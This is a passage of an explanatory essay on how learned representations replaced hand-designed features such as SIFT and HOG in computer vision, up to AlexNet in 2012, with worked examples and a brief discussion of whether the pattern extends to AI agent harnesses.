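# From hand-designed features to learned representations: the pattern in machine learning and whether it now extends to AI agents

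## What it means to design features by hand or to learn them

In machine learning, programs get part of their behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The size of that part has changed over the years. For decades, researchers who wanted a computer to recognise an object in a photograph worked out by hand the formulas that turned the photograph into useful measurements, and left only the final decision to learning. Between 2012 and 2015, neural networks that learn their own measurements displaced most of those formulas in computer vision. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) wrote in *Deep Learning for AI* that the field "rapidly abandoned previous hand-engineered approaches", though all three had helped to develop the method that replaced them. Many researchers see this as part of a general pattern in which the hand-designed parts of AI systems give way to learned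 ones. Some expect the pattern to extend to the code that turns a language model into an agent able to carry out long tasks.

### Features and classifiers

A feature is a number that a program computes from raw data, such as pixels, and uses to make a decision. A classifier is the part of the program that turns features into the decision. To separate photographs of lemons from photographs of limes, a program could measure how far green exceeds red on average across the fruit, and label the photograph "lime" if this average exceeds a threshold. The average is the feature and the comparison is the classifier. With several features, a linear classifier multiplies each one by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold.

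Giving the pixels directly to such a classifier works badly. An 800 by 600 pixel photograph is a list of 1,440,000 numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) point out in *Image Classification*, a University of Washington lecture, that nearly all of these numbers change when the camera moves. Comparing two images number by number works no better. They give the example of a portrait that has been partly covered, shifted by one pixel or tinted. Each altered version is the same numerical distance from the original, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

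In a review article for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) use the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Photographs of two Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same position against similar backgrounds may match closely. A linear classifier on raw pixels will therefore group the Samoyed with the wolf instead of with the other Samoyed. Good features have to differ between dog and wolf but stay much the same whatever the pose, lighting or background.

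For a long time people supplied such features. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described the usual recognition system as a fixed feature extractor followed by a trainable classifier. The extractor held most of the knowledge about the task and took most of the design effort. The system's accuracy depended largely on the quality of the extractor, and engineers had to build a new one for each problem. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) explained that feature engineering uses human ingenuity and prior knowledge to make up for what learning algorithms cannot extract from the data. If this is right, the need for feature engineering should shrink as the algorithms improve.

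### One filter, set by hand and then learned

An edge, a place where brightness changes sharply, is about the simplest useful feature in an image. A programmer can find vertical edges by sliding a filter along each row of pixels. A filter is a small set of numbers; at each position the program multiplies every number by the pixel it covers and adds the products. Take the filter [−1, 0, 1] and three neighbouring pixels with brightness 10, 10 and 50:

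(−1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 50) = 40

On a uniform stretch such as 50, 50, 50, the sum is 0, so an output far from zero marks an edge. The sign shows the edge's direction, so a drop such as 50, 10, 10 gives −40. Whoever designed this filter already knew what an edge was and chose the three numbers to detect it.

Now treat the numbers as unknowns, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and start them at random values: 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. On the same pixels the output y is 2 − 1 + 15 = 16, while the target t is 40. Measure the error as the squared difference, E = (y − t)², which comes to 576. Gradient descent reduces this error step by step. For each weight, the program calculates how fast the error would rise if the weight grew a little; this rate is the gradient. It then moves the weight a small distance in the opposite direction:

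new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate, here 0.0001, controls the size of the step. The gradient for each weight in this filter is 2(y − t) times the pixel that the weight multiplies, so the weight on the brightest pixel changes the most.

| Weight | Pixel | Starting value | Gradient | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 10 | 0.2 | −480 | 0.248 |
| w₂ | 10 | −0.1 | −480 | −0.052 |
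| w₃ | 50 | 0.3 | −2,400 | 0.54 |

With the new weights, the output is 28.96 and the error drops from 576 to about 122. Further steps bring the output arbitrarily close to 40.

But they do not produce −1, 0, 1. Training on this row alone settles near 0.29, −0.01 and 0.74, and that filter gives about 51 on the row 50, 50, 50, which has no edge. One example is not enough to determine three unknown numbers. If we add the row 50, 50, 50 with target 0 and the row 10, 50, 50 with target 40, [−1, 0, 1] becomes the only filter that fits all the examples. With learning, the programmer no longer has to choose the numbers, but someone has to collect examples that determine them.

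*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, runs the same exercise on a small artificial image with a filter of two numbers. The hand-set filter is [1, −1]. Ten steps of gradient descent from a random start produce [1.04, −0.93]. Training only recovered a known answer, because the targets came from the hand-set filter. Learning filters is useful in practice when they are larger and stacked in several layers because, as the textbook notes, a person may then be unable to specify what each one should do.

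### From one filter to a trained network

A neural network for images arranges many filters in layers, with each layer's outputs becoming the next layer's inputs. Between layers, a simple non-linear function acts on each output, most often by replacing negative numbers with zero. Without it, the stacked weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. After training, according to LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, the first layer typically detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, and later layers detect parts of objects and then whole objects. Features whose formulas come from training on data make up a learned representation.

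The worked example gave the filter a target, but the inner filters of a network have none. People label each image "Samoyed" or "wolf", so the error is measured only at the network's output. The chain rule of calculus shows how each inner weight affects that error. Suppose the next layer multiplies the filter's output by a weight v to give the final output y. A small increase in w₁ then changes y by v times the first pixel times that increase, so the gradient for w₁ becomes 2(y − t) × v × pixel. The same reasoning works backwards through any number of layers, and this procedure is called backpropagation. The best value for an early filter therefore depends on what the later layers do with its output.

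A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position in an image. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues argued that if every unit were instead connected to every pixel with its own weight, a layer of 100 units would need tens of thousands of weights even for a small image of several hundred pixels, and the network would have to learn to detect the same stroke separately at each position. LeNet-5, their network for recognising handwritten characters, begins with six filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each filter has 25 weights and one added constant, so the layer has only 156 numbers to learn for its 122,304 connections. Other layers average neighbouring outputs, which makes the exact position of a stroke matter less.

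This efficiency depends on the designers' assumptions, fixed before training, that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. Researchers call such a built-in assumption an inductive bias. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that no learning technique can succeed without some prior knowledge of the task. They put that knowledge into the network's architecture instead of into hand-designed features.

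End-to-end training means adjusting every stage of a system together, from raw input to final output, against one measure of error. Karpathy notes in *Convolutional Neural Networks* that the path from raw pixels to class scores in a convolutional network is one differentiable function, so one measure of error can be used to correct all of it. Older systems for reading documents had separate stages that found the relevant field on the page, cut the writing into characters, recognised each character, and checked the result against a grammar. Engineers tuned each stage by itself and then adjusted the assembled system by hand, a step LeCun and colleagues thought tedious and "almost certainly suboptimal".

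Separate training also required people to label badly cut characters so that the recogniser could learn to reject them. Some of these labels are ambiguous. If a 4 is cut in two, for example, it is unclear whether the right half should count as a 1 or as nothing. Training on whole strings avoids the problem because people only have to label the correct string. However, each stage must be differentiable almost everywhere, so that the effect of a small change in its weights on the final error can be calculated. A hand-written rule that cuts wherever a gap exceeds three pixels does not meet this requirement, so engineers must replace it with something smoother or leave it outside the training.

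### The levels at which people design

People still have a great deal to decide when a system learns its features. They can choose between hand design and learning at several levels of the system.

| Level | Design by hand | Learning or automatic search |
|---|---|---|
| Features | A person writes the formula that turns pixels into numbers | Gradient descent sets the weights of the filters |
| Network architecture | A person chooses the layers and how they connect | A program tries many candidate networks and keeps the best |
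| Training objective | A person writes the measure of error that training reduces | A program looks for a measure that yields better trained models |
| Program around a model | A person writes the instructions, tools and control code | A program, often a language model itself, writes variants and tests them |

The word "learned" is used more loosely further down the table. For features, it means that gradient descent adjusts millions of weights at once, calculating a direction for each. In the lower rows, it usually means trial and selection, where every trial may require training or running a complete system. People still have to define the candidates and the score for any such search.

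The bottom row needs two more terms. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps, using tools and reading their results. A harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: prompts, tools, memory rules and control code. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. For example, the documentation for Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), identifies Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what text the model receives, where the system stores its state, when validation runs and when execution may stop. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the term more broadly, counting even the choice of model and its sampling settings as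 part of the harness.

### The claim and the questions

In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) applied the pattern to agents. They wrote that, in the history of machine learning, "hand-designed solutions are eventually replaced by learned solutions", and they attributed the change to growing computing power and data, citing Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Because "eventually" sets no date, a defender of the claim can always say that a surviving hand-designed part has not been replaced yet. "Replaced" could mean that human design disappeared or that it moved to another level of the table, and the two readings have very different implications for someone deciding what to build.

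Each case in the chapters that follow therefore has to answer the same four questions:

- What did people design by hand?
- What replaced it?
- What made the replacement possible?
- What did people still design afterwards?

In their 1998 character recogniser, LeCun and colleagues replaced hand-made features with filters trained on pixel images. They attributed this change to cheap machines with fast arithmetic, large databases of examples, and learning methods that could handle inputs with many dimensions. People still chose the layers and connections, and scaled and centred each character beforehand. They also drew the targets for one of the last layers. Each target was a stylised picture of a character on a grid of 7 by 12 dots, and the layer's 84 output values had to match it.

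A commercial system built around this network read millions of bank cheques, yet most machine-learning researchers had dropped neural networks by the late 1990s, and the computer-vision community ignored them. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recall that researchers widely believed useful multistage feature extractors could not be learned without a lot of prior knowledge. Many also expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, settings of the weights from which no small change reduces the error. This turned out to be rare in large networks, but computer-vision researchers spent the following decade improving hand-designed features.

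## Recognising objects with hand-designed features, 1999 to 2011

Most features that researchers designed in those years start from the change in brightness around each pixel, which the filter [−1, 0, 1] measures. Measuring this change along the row and along the column gives an arrow at each pixel. Its length shows how sharp the change is, and its direction shows which way the brightness rises. Researchers call this arrow the image gradient (it has nothing to do with the training error of the previous chapter). Designers had to summarise thousands of these arrows in a way that stayed the same when the lighting or camera position changed.

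### SIFT: matching patches between photographs

In the 1990s, commercial recognition systems mostly compared the image with a stored template. This worked in factories, where engineers control the pose and lighting of each object, but was impractical elsewhere. Lowe (1999), in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features*, proposed describing many small patches of an object separately, so that a few visible patches are enough to recognise it when the rest is hidden. He called the method the Scale Invariant Feature Transform, or SIFT. It produces a descriptor for each patch. A descriptor is a list of features that summarises an image or a patch of one. The original SIFT descriptor had 160 numbers. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, reduced it to 128 and gave the method its standard form.

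The first step chooses the patches so that their size scales with the object's size in the image. The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next, which leaves blobs of roughly one size at each level. A pixel becomes a candidate keypoint if its value is higher than those of all 26 neighbours or lower than all of them, counting eight neighbours in its own level and nine in each of the levels above and below. The level where a keypoint is found gives it a size as well as a position. If the object appears half as large in a second photograph, the same spot stands out at half the blur, so the program describes a patch half as wide.

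The program discards candidate points with low contrast, because noise easily shifts them, and points on long straight edges, because they could lie anywhere along the edge. In Lowe's example, an image of 233 by 189 pixels, the contrast test reduces the candidates from 832 to 729, and the edge test reduces them to 536.

The next step corrects for rotation. Around each keypoint, the program sorts the gradients by direction into 36 bins of 10 degrees each, with stronger gradients counting for more. The bin with the largest total gives the keypoint's orientation, and the program measures all later directions relative to it. Turning the photograph by 30 degrees turns both the orientation and the gradients by 30 degrees, so the relative directions don't change. About 15% of keypoints have a second direction that is nearly as strong, and for these the program creates an extra keypoint at the same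 place.

The descriptor has to tolerate small changes of viewpoint, which shift the details of a patch relative to one another. Lowe divided the patch into a 4 by 4 grid and counted how many gradients in each square pointed in each of eight directions, which gives 128 numbers. A gradient can move by up to four sample positions and still fall in the same square. Lowe took the idea from a model of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge of a certain direction anywhere within a small area. Edelman, Intrator and Poggio simulated such neurons and recognised objects turned by 20 degrees with 94% accuracy, against 35% when they compared gradients directly.

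The program must also handle changes in lighting. Adding a constant to every pixel doesn't change the 128 numbers, because they depend only on differences between pixels. Multiplying every pixel by a constant multiplies all 128 numbers equally, so the program cancels the effect by scaling the list to length one. Light from a new direction is harder to correct for because it strengthens some gradients far more than others. The program therefore caps each number at 0.2 and scales the list again, which gives more weight to the gradients' directions than to their strengths.

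Lowe did not train these steps on examples, but he used data to choose their settings. He altered 32 photographs artificially, so that he knew where each keypoint should reappear, and compared the results of different settings. To choose the descriptor's size, he tilted surfaces by 50 degrees, added noise, and looked up each patch among 40,000 stored ones. Accuracy improved as the descriptor grew to a 4 by 4 grid with eight directions. Larger descriptors could do worse because they were more sensitive to distortion. He also found the cap of 0.2 by experiment.

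To recognise an object, the program looks up the closest stored descriptor for each patch. It rejects the match if a descriptor from a different object is nearly as close (a distance ratio above 0.8). In Lowe's tests, this rule removed 90% of the false matches and fewer than 5% of the correct ones. Three matches that agree on the object's position, size and orientation can be enough to identify it. On a 2 GHz Pentium 4, the whole process took less than 0.3 seconds for a cluttered scene. It worked for flat textured surfaces turned by up to about 50 degrees and solid objects turned by up to about 30 degrees. Engineers later used SIFT widely to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

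### HOG: describing the outline of a person

SIFT finds a particular object that the program has seen before, such as one toy train. Recognising a category is a different problem, since two pedestrians in different clothes may have no matching patches. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, Dalal and Triggs (2005) designed a descriptor, HOG, for the outline that pedestrians share. Like SIFT, HOG counts gradients by direction. But SIFT describes scattered keypoints, each with its own size and orientation, while HOG covers a whole window with a regular grid at one scale and does not rotate anything. The direction of an edge is useful evidence for detecting people because they are mostly upright in photographs.

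The calculation starts with a window of 64 by 128 pixels. At each pixel, the program applies the filter [−1, 0, 1] horizontally and vertically. If the left and right neighbours have brightness 10 and 50, and those above and below have 20 and 50, the differences are 40 and 30. The gradient then has length √(40² + 30²) = 50 and an angle of about 36.9 degrees.

The program then adds this gradient to the histogram for its cell, a block of 8 by 8 pixels. Each histogram has nine bins, each 20 degrees wide, covering angles from 0 to 180 degrees. Opposite directions share a bin, so a dark coat against snow counts the same as a pale coat against a dark wall. This gradient's angle, 36.9 degrees, lies between the bin centres at 30 and 50 degrees, so the program splits its magnitude between those two bins in proportion to closeness, adding 32.8 to the first and 17.2 to the second. It also splits magnitudes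 between neighbouring cells, so the numbers change only gradually when the person moves slightly.

Contrast varies within a photograph, for example where half the person stands in shadow. The program therefore groups the cells into blocks of 2 by 2, joins their four histograms into a list v of 4 × 9 = 36 numbers, and scales the list:

v → v / √(‖v‖² + ε²)

Here ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the list and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, the list (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and so does (6, 8), which has twice the contrast.

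Blocks overlap, because each one starts a single cell after the last. The window is 8 cells wide and 16 cells high, so a block 2 cells wide fits in 7 positions across and 15 down. That makes 105 blocks:

7 × 15 × 36 = 3,780

Without the overlap there would be only 32 blocks and 1,152 numbers. Most cells appear in four blocks, each time scaled against different neighbours.

Finally, a linear classifier decides from the 3,780 numbers whether the window contains a person. Dalal and Triggs trained it as a support vector machine (SVM), a method for finding the weights that separate two classes by the widest margin. To find people anywhere in a photograph, the program moves the window across it in small steps, repeats the search on smaller copies of the photograph, then removes overlapping detections. According to Ramalingam's University of Utah lecture *Human detection using histogram of oriented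 gradients*, the most important cells are those that usually contain the contours of the head, shoulders and feet.

Dalal and Triggs varied the stages of this calculation one at a time and compared miss rates, the share of people the detector failed to find, at a threshold that allowed one false alarm per 10,000 windows. Blurring the image before taking gradients, a common precaution against noise, raised the miss rate from 11% to 20%. Adding direction bins helped up to about nine, and cells 6 to 8 pixels wide did best. Leaving out the contrast normalisation lowered performance by 27%, the largest effect among these choices, while increasing the overlap between blocks improved performance by 4%. They concluded that a good detector needs fine gradients, fine direction bins, fairly coarse cells, and careful normalisation in overlapping blocks.

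HOG separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing MIT pedestrian dataset, so that dataset had become too easy for comparing good detectors. Dalal and Triggs made a harder one, with over 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses and surroundings.

The best settings for detecting people did not suit every object. Dalal's settings, which Ramalingam reproduces, use nine bins for cats, dogs and horses, but 18 bins over the full 360 degrees for cars, buses, bicycles, cows and sheep. The window's shape, the brightness correction and the type of normalisation also differ by class. Researchers were still adjusting the feature extractor for each new problem, a practice LeCun and colleagues had complained about in 1998.

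### Visual words and Fisher vectors: classifying a whole image

A photograph may yield thousands of SIFT descriptors, and the number varies between photographs, but an ordinary classifier needs a list of fixed length. Researchers borrowed a solution from text analysis, where a program can often guess a document's topic by counting its words and ignoring their order.

Images have no words, so the program must first build a vocabulary. It collects descriptors from many training images and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which alternates between assigning each descriptor to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its group. The resulting centres are the visual words. For a new image, the program replaces each descriptor with the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. With a vocabulary of four words, an image with six patches might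 become (3, 0, 2, 1). This list of counts is called a bag of visual words, and a classifier trained on such lists decides whether the image contains, say, a boat.

The count does not record where each patch was. A spatial pyramid recovers some of this information by dividing the image into grids and making a separate count for each square. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes a system from the University of Amsterdam that applied this method to candidate regions of an image. The system used three variants of SIFT, each with a vocabulary of 4,000 words, and a four-level pyramid. If the levels have 1, 4, 9 and 16 squares, there are 30 counts for each variant, and 3 × 4,000 × 30 = 360,000 numbers describe each region.

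Replacing a descriptor with its nearest word also loses detail. If the only word is at 10 on a one-dimensional scale, an image with two descriptors at 11 and an image with two at 8 both get a count of 2. Fisher vectors, which Florent Perronnin and colleagues introduced to image classification from 2007, record how the descriptors differ from the word. Instead of running k-means, the program fits a mixture of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped distributions, each with a mean and a variance. For each Gaussian, it then records, roughly, the average deviation of the image's descriptors from the mean and how their spread compares with the variance. In the example, the average deviations are +1 and −2, so the two images now have different records. Descriptors at 9 and 11 have the same average deviation as descriptors at 6 and 14, but a smaller spread.

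If the vocabulary has K Gaussians and each descriptor has D numbers, the Fisher vector has about 2KD numbers. With 256 Gaussians and descriptors shortened to 64 numbers, that is 32,768. A small vocabulary can give a long, detailed description, and a simple linear classifier works well on it.

### Deformable part models: HOG with movable parts

A single HOG template is rigid, so one that fits a standing pedestrian does not fit a cyclist leaning forward, and none fits a bicycle seen from both the side and the front. In 2008, Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan added movable parts to the template in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*. Their detector scored twice as high at finding people as the best entry in the 2006 PASCAL competition.

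The model has a coarse root filter for the whole object and several part filters that work at twice the resolution. For a face, the root might capture the outline and the parts might capture the eyes, nose and mouth. A filter here is a grid of weights on HOG features, so the root does the same job as Dalal and Triggs' classifier. Each part has an ideal position relative to the root, and moving it away from there lowers the score, as if a spring joined the two:

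score = root response + Σ (part response − spring cost) + constant

The spring penalty is a quadratic function of the distance a part moves. Suppose a head filter gives 2.0 at its ideal position and 5.0 three steps to the right, and the penalty is 0.1 times the squared distance. Moving the head three steps subtracts 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, so it contributes 4.1 and the program places it there. If the strong response were six steps away, the penalty would be 3.6, leaving only 1.4, and the head would stay at its ideal position. The program does this for every part and every possible root position, using an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of positions instead of its square.

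Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, also used several models per category, such as one for bicycles from the side and one for bicycles from the front. The training images only had boxes around whole objects, because marking parts is slow and often ambiguous. For example, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, ask what the right parts of a sofa would be. Because the part positions weren't labelled, the program alternated between finding the best-scoring positions in each training image with the weights fixed and retraining the weights with those positions fixed. The result depended on the starting point, which people chose using rules of thumb, such as grouping the boxes by their proportions and placing a fixed number of parts where the root filter's weights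 were strongest.

The 2013 article reports what each addition contributed to finding people in the 2007 PASCAL images. The score is average precision, which here ranges from 0 to 1. It rises as more objects are found and falls with false alarms.

| Model | Average precision for "person" |
|---|---|
| One root filter | 0.12 |
| Three root filters | 0.30 |
| Three root filters, left- and right-facing versions | 0.31 |
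| Three root filters with parts | 0.36 |
| Three root filters with parts, left- and right-facing versions | 0.42 |

The HOG features were the same kind in every row. Most of the improvement came from using three templates, because many people in these photographs are visible only from the waist up, for instance behind a desk.

### What was learned and what was not

Machine learning was therefore already doing much of the work in these systems.

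| System | Learned from data | Designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT matching | Nothing; Lowe tuned the settings by experiment | Keypoints, orientation, descriptor, matching rules |
| HOG detector | 3,780 weights and a threshold | Gradients, bins, cells, blocks, normalisation |
| Bag of visual words | The vocabulary and the classifier | SIFT, vocabulary size, pyramid |
| Fisher vector | The Gaussians and the classifier | SIFT, number of Gaussians, which statistics to record |
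| Deformable part model | Root and part filters, springs, part positions | HOG, number of parts and templates, starting positions |

Training could not change how descriptors were computed from pixels. If a detector confused horses with cows, training could adjust the weights on its HOG features but not the features themselves. The visual vocabulary was learned, but without class labels. K-means grouped descriptors by similarity, so it might merge two patterns that distinguish a horse from a cow and keep several words for kinds of grass. The classifier could not then tell those two patterns apart.

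Researchers improved the descriptors in response to errors. Dalal and Triggs proposed variants, tested them and kept the best. This resembles automatic search, except that a researcher had to think of each variant and program it, which limited them to a few choices at a time.

### Slower progress on PASCAL VOC

Researchers compared such systems mainly on the PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, describe it as the accepted benchmark for object detection. It covered 20 everyday categories, such as aeroplanes and potted plants. In the classification task, systems had to decide whether each category appeared in an image. In the detection task, they had to draw a box around every object from these categories, and a box counted only if it overlapped the true one by more than 50%. Mean average precision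 is the average of the 20 categories' scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Detection was much harder than classification. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues report in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that the best 2012 scores for boats were 85.4 in classification and 24.9 in detection. They suggest that a classifier can use the water around a boat as a clue, but that the water hardly helps a detector place a box around the boat.

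Deformable part models won the detection competition in 2008 and 2009. In 2010 three systems had a higher mean score, and according to Felzenszwalb and colleagues, all three extended the part models with more features, more context and more parts. The table shows mean average precision on the 2010 test images. The first two figures are averages of the 20 scores in the 2013 article by Felzenszwalb and colleagues, and the others come from Girshick and colleagues.

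| System | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part models, 2010 entry, basic version | 29.9 |
| The same, with adjusted boxes and scores that take other objects in the image into account | 33.8 |
| Amsterdam system, bags of visual words on candidate regions | 35.1 |
| SegDPM, part models combined with a system that labels pixels | 40.4 |

SegDPM led the VOC 2010 ranking in 2013. By then the leading systems were complicated combinations of components, and most of the additions did not change the underlying descriptors. One addition, the context step, lowers the score of a car if the same image seems to contain a sofa. The best entry on the newer test images of the 2012 competition averaged 40.9, with scores from 61.6 for aeroplanes to 17.4 for chairs.

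Girshick and colleagues wrote that progress had been slow from 2010 to 2012, with small gains from combining systems and from minor variants of successful methods. They had a reason to stress this because they were presenting a competing approach, though Girshick had also helped build the part models. Everingham and colleagues, who ran the challenge, were less negative. They saw important progress, though it was less steady than one might expect, and warned that new ideas may need time before they score well. But they also found that the usual scores overstated how well systems detected people, because people appear in so many of the images. After they corrected for this, "person" fell from tenth place among the 20 categories to third from last, slightly ahead of potted plants and chairs, despite years of research on detecting people.

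### Why researchers preferred hand-designed features

Labelled data was scarce. The PASCAL data had about 10,000 images with 25,000 objects, or around 1,250 per category, according to slides on the part models by Felzenszwalb, McAllester and colleagues. The VOC organisers had hoped to have cheap online workers draw the boxes around objects, but the quality was too low, so they used trained annotators. Even in 2013, Girshick and colleagues judged that there was too little labelled detection data to train a large convolutional network on it alone. By contrast, a HOG detector learns only 3,781 numbers from its examples, and SIFT can recognise an object from a single training photograph because its descriptor is not learned from examples. The designers had built in the knowledge that changes in brightness and contrast and small shifts do not matter, which a learned representation would have had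 to find in the data.

The hand-designed systems also suited the computers of the time. SIFT ran on an ordinary PC. Training a linear SVM is a convex problem, so it avoids the poor local minima that many researchers feared in neural networks. Training the part models could still get stuck in local minima because it also involved finding the part positions, but training the weights with those positions fixed was convex.

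Felzenszwalb and colleagues observed that simple models had often beaten sophisticated ones, in vision and other fields. Until shortly before their paper, for example, speech recognition and translation programs that relied on counts of short word sequences had outperformed those that used grammar. The researchers attributed this partly to the difficulty of training rich models, so they added complexity gradually and checked each time that performance held up.

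People could also understand the features. HOG describes each cell with 36 numbers, which cover nine gradient directions, each normalised in four ways. Felzenszwalb and colleagues analysed many of these lists statistically and found that 11 combinations of the numbers held nearly all the information. Because they knew what each number stood for, they could use the pattern in those combinations to design a simpler descriptor of 13 numbers, nine for direction and four for the overall strength of the gradients nearby. It detected objects just as well with less computation. In practice they used 31 numbers, because some categories benefited from distinguishing light-to-dark edges from dark-to-light ones.

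At the end of his 2004 paper, Lowe wrote that learning features for particular categories would be especially important where objects vary widely in appearance, and he cited early work that had done this on a small scale. In the long term, he expected systems to use both hand-designed and learned features, in a mix that depended on how much training data each category had.

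## Learned features overtake them: ImageNet in 2012 and object detection in 2014

The networks that replaced SIFT and HOG used a design older than either descriptor. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, a researcher at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published a network that learned to recognise simple patterns wherever they appeared in an image. Similar networks trained with labels could recognise handwritten digits by 1989, but they did not replace hand-designed features on photographs until 2012.

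### Learned features before 2012

Early character-reading machines needed each character in a standard position, and centring a noisy or distorted character was difficult. Fukushima's *Neocognitron* (1980) avoided centring by alternating layers of detecting cells with layers of pooling cells, an arrangement based on Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex. Detecting cells in the same group share input weights, as they do in a convolutional network. Each pooling cell covers a small neighbourhood of one group and responds strongly if any cell there does, so its output hardly changes when the pattern moves slightly and a different detecting cell responds. In the last layer, each pooling cell covers the whole image.

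The Neocognitron had no training algorithm that used labels, as Girshick and colleagues note. For each training image, the program chose the detecting cells with the largest outputs, strengthened their connections to the active inputs, and made the same change to the rest of their group. After many repetitions, each cell in the last layer responded to only one training pattern, whatever its position. But this rule strengthens the response to any pattern that occurs in the images, whether or not it helps to separate the classes. K-means had the same weakness when used to build visual vocabularies. In 1989, LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network on labeled images with backpropagation, and LeNet-5 followed in 1998.

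Photographs were harder than handwritten digits, which are a few pen strokes on a plain background and fall into only ten classes. Objects in photographs vary far more, so a network needs many more examples, yet the usual labelled collections held only tens of thousands of images. Caltech-101, a common benchmark, typically provided 15 to 30 training images per category. Large networks on large images also needed too much arithmetic for the computers of the time. In the prologue to a 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the team that built the winning network of 2012 recalled that many colleagues had blamed the method rather than the shortage of data and computing power.

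### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet supplied the missing examples. Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators began building it in 2007, using the noun categories of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, about 650 per category. The images came from Flickr and other search engines, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked them. The PASCAL organisers had found such workers too unreliable at drawing boxes, but for most ImageNet images the workers only had to confirm that a given object was present.

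The annual challenge began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories, none of them a subcategory of another. Contestants received about 1.2 million labelled training images and had to classify test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. In 2012 the classification data contained 1,431,167 images, about 66 times as many as that year's PASCAL dataset.

Each image had one official label, even if it showed several things, so systems could make five guesses. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the official label was not among the five. The best entry of 2010 averaged the predictions of six models built on different features and had a top-5 error of 28.2%. A later system that used Fisher vectors reduced this to 25.7% on the same test images.

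### AlexNet layer by layer

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described the network, later called AlexNet, that won the 2012 challenge. Its input is the red, green and blue values of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The researchers rescaled and cropped each photograph and subtracted the average training image, but they computed no features before feeding the pixels to the network.

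The network has eight layers with learned weights. In the first layer, each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights and one added constant. Sliding a filter across the image produces a map of its outputs. Filters in later layers cover a small area of many of the previous layer's maps at once.

| Layer | Structure | Numbers to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 in 3 colours, moving 4 pixels at a time | 35,000 |
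| 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 in 48 maps | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 in 256 maps | 885,000 |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 in 192 maps | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 in 192 maps | 443,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 units, each using all 9,216 outputs of the layers below | 37.8 million |
| 7 | 4,096 units, each using all of layer 6 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | 1,000 units, one per category | 4.1 million |

The network has about 61 million weights. The five convolutional layers contain under 4% of them, because each filter reuses its weights at every position. After layers 1, 2 and 5, a pooling step keeps only the largest output in each 3 by 3 area and moves two positions at a time, which roughly halves the width of each map. The last layer's 1,000 outputs become probabilities, and training raises the probability of the correct label.

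Each unit in the first seven layers is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero. Earlier networks mostly used smooth functions such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs and has a slope of about 0.01 at an input of 3. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope, so the weights leading into a unit with a large input hardly change. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for any positive input. In a test on small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh. Krizhevsky and colleagues ranked the use of ReLUs as the most important of their unusual design choices.

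The network was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. Half of the filters therefore went on each of two GPUs, and the halves exchanged results only at certain layers. As a result, layer 2 filters cover 48 maps instead of 96. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times.

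There was a serious risk of overfitting, which means fitting the training images so closely that the network does badly on new ones. A label chosen from 1,000 categories carries about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels carry about 12 million bits, while the network had 60 million weights to set. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced the risk in two main ways:

- **Data augmentation.** They trained on random 224 by 224 patches of each 256 by 256 image and on mirror images of these patches, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph. They also shifted the colours slightly at random, because an object remains the same object under a different light.
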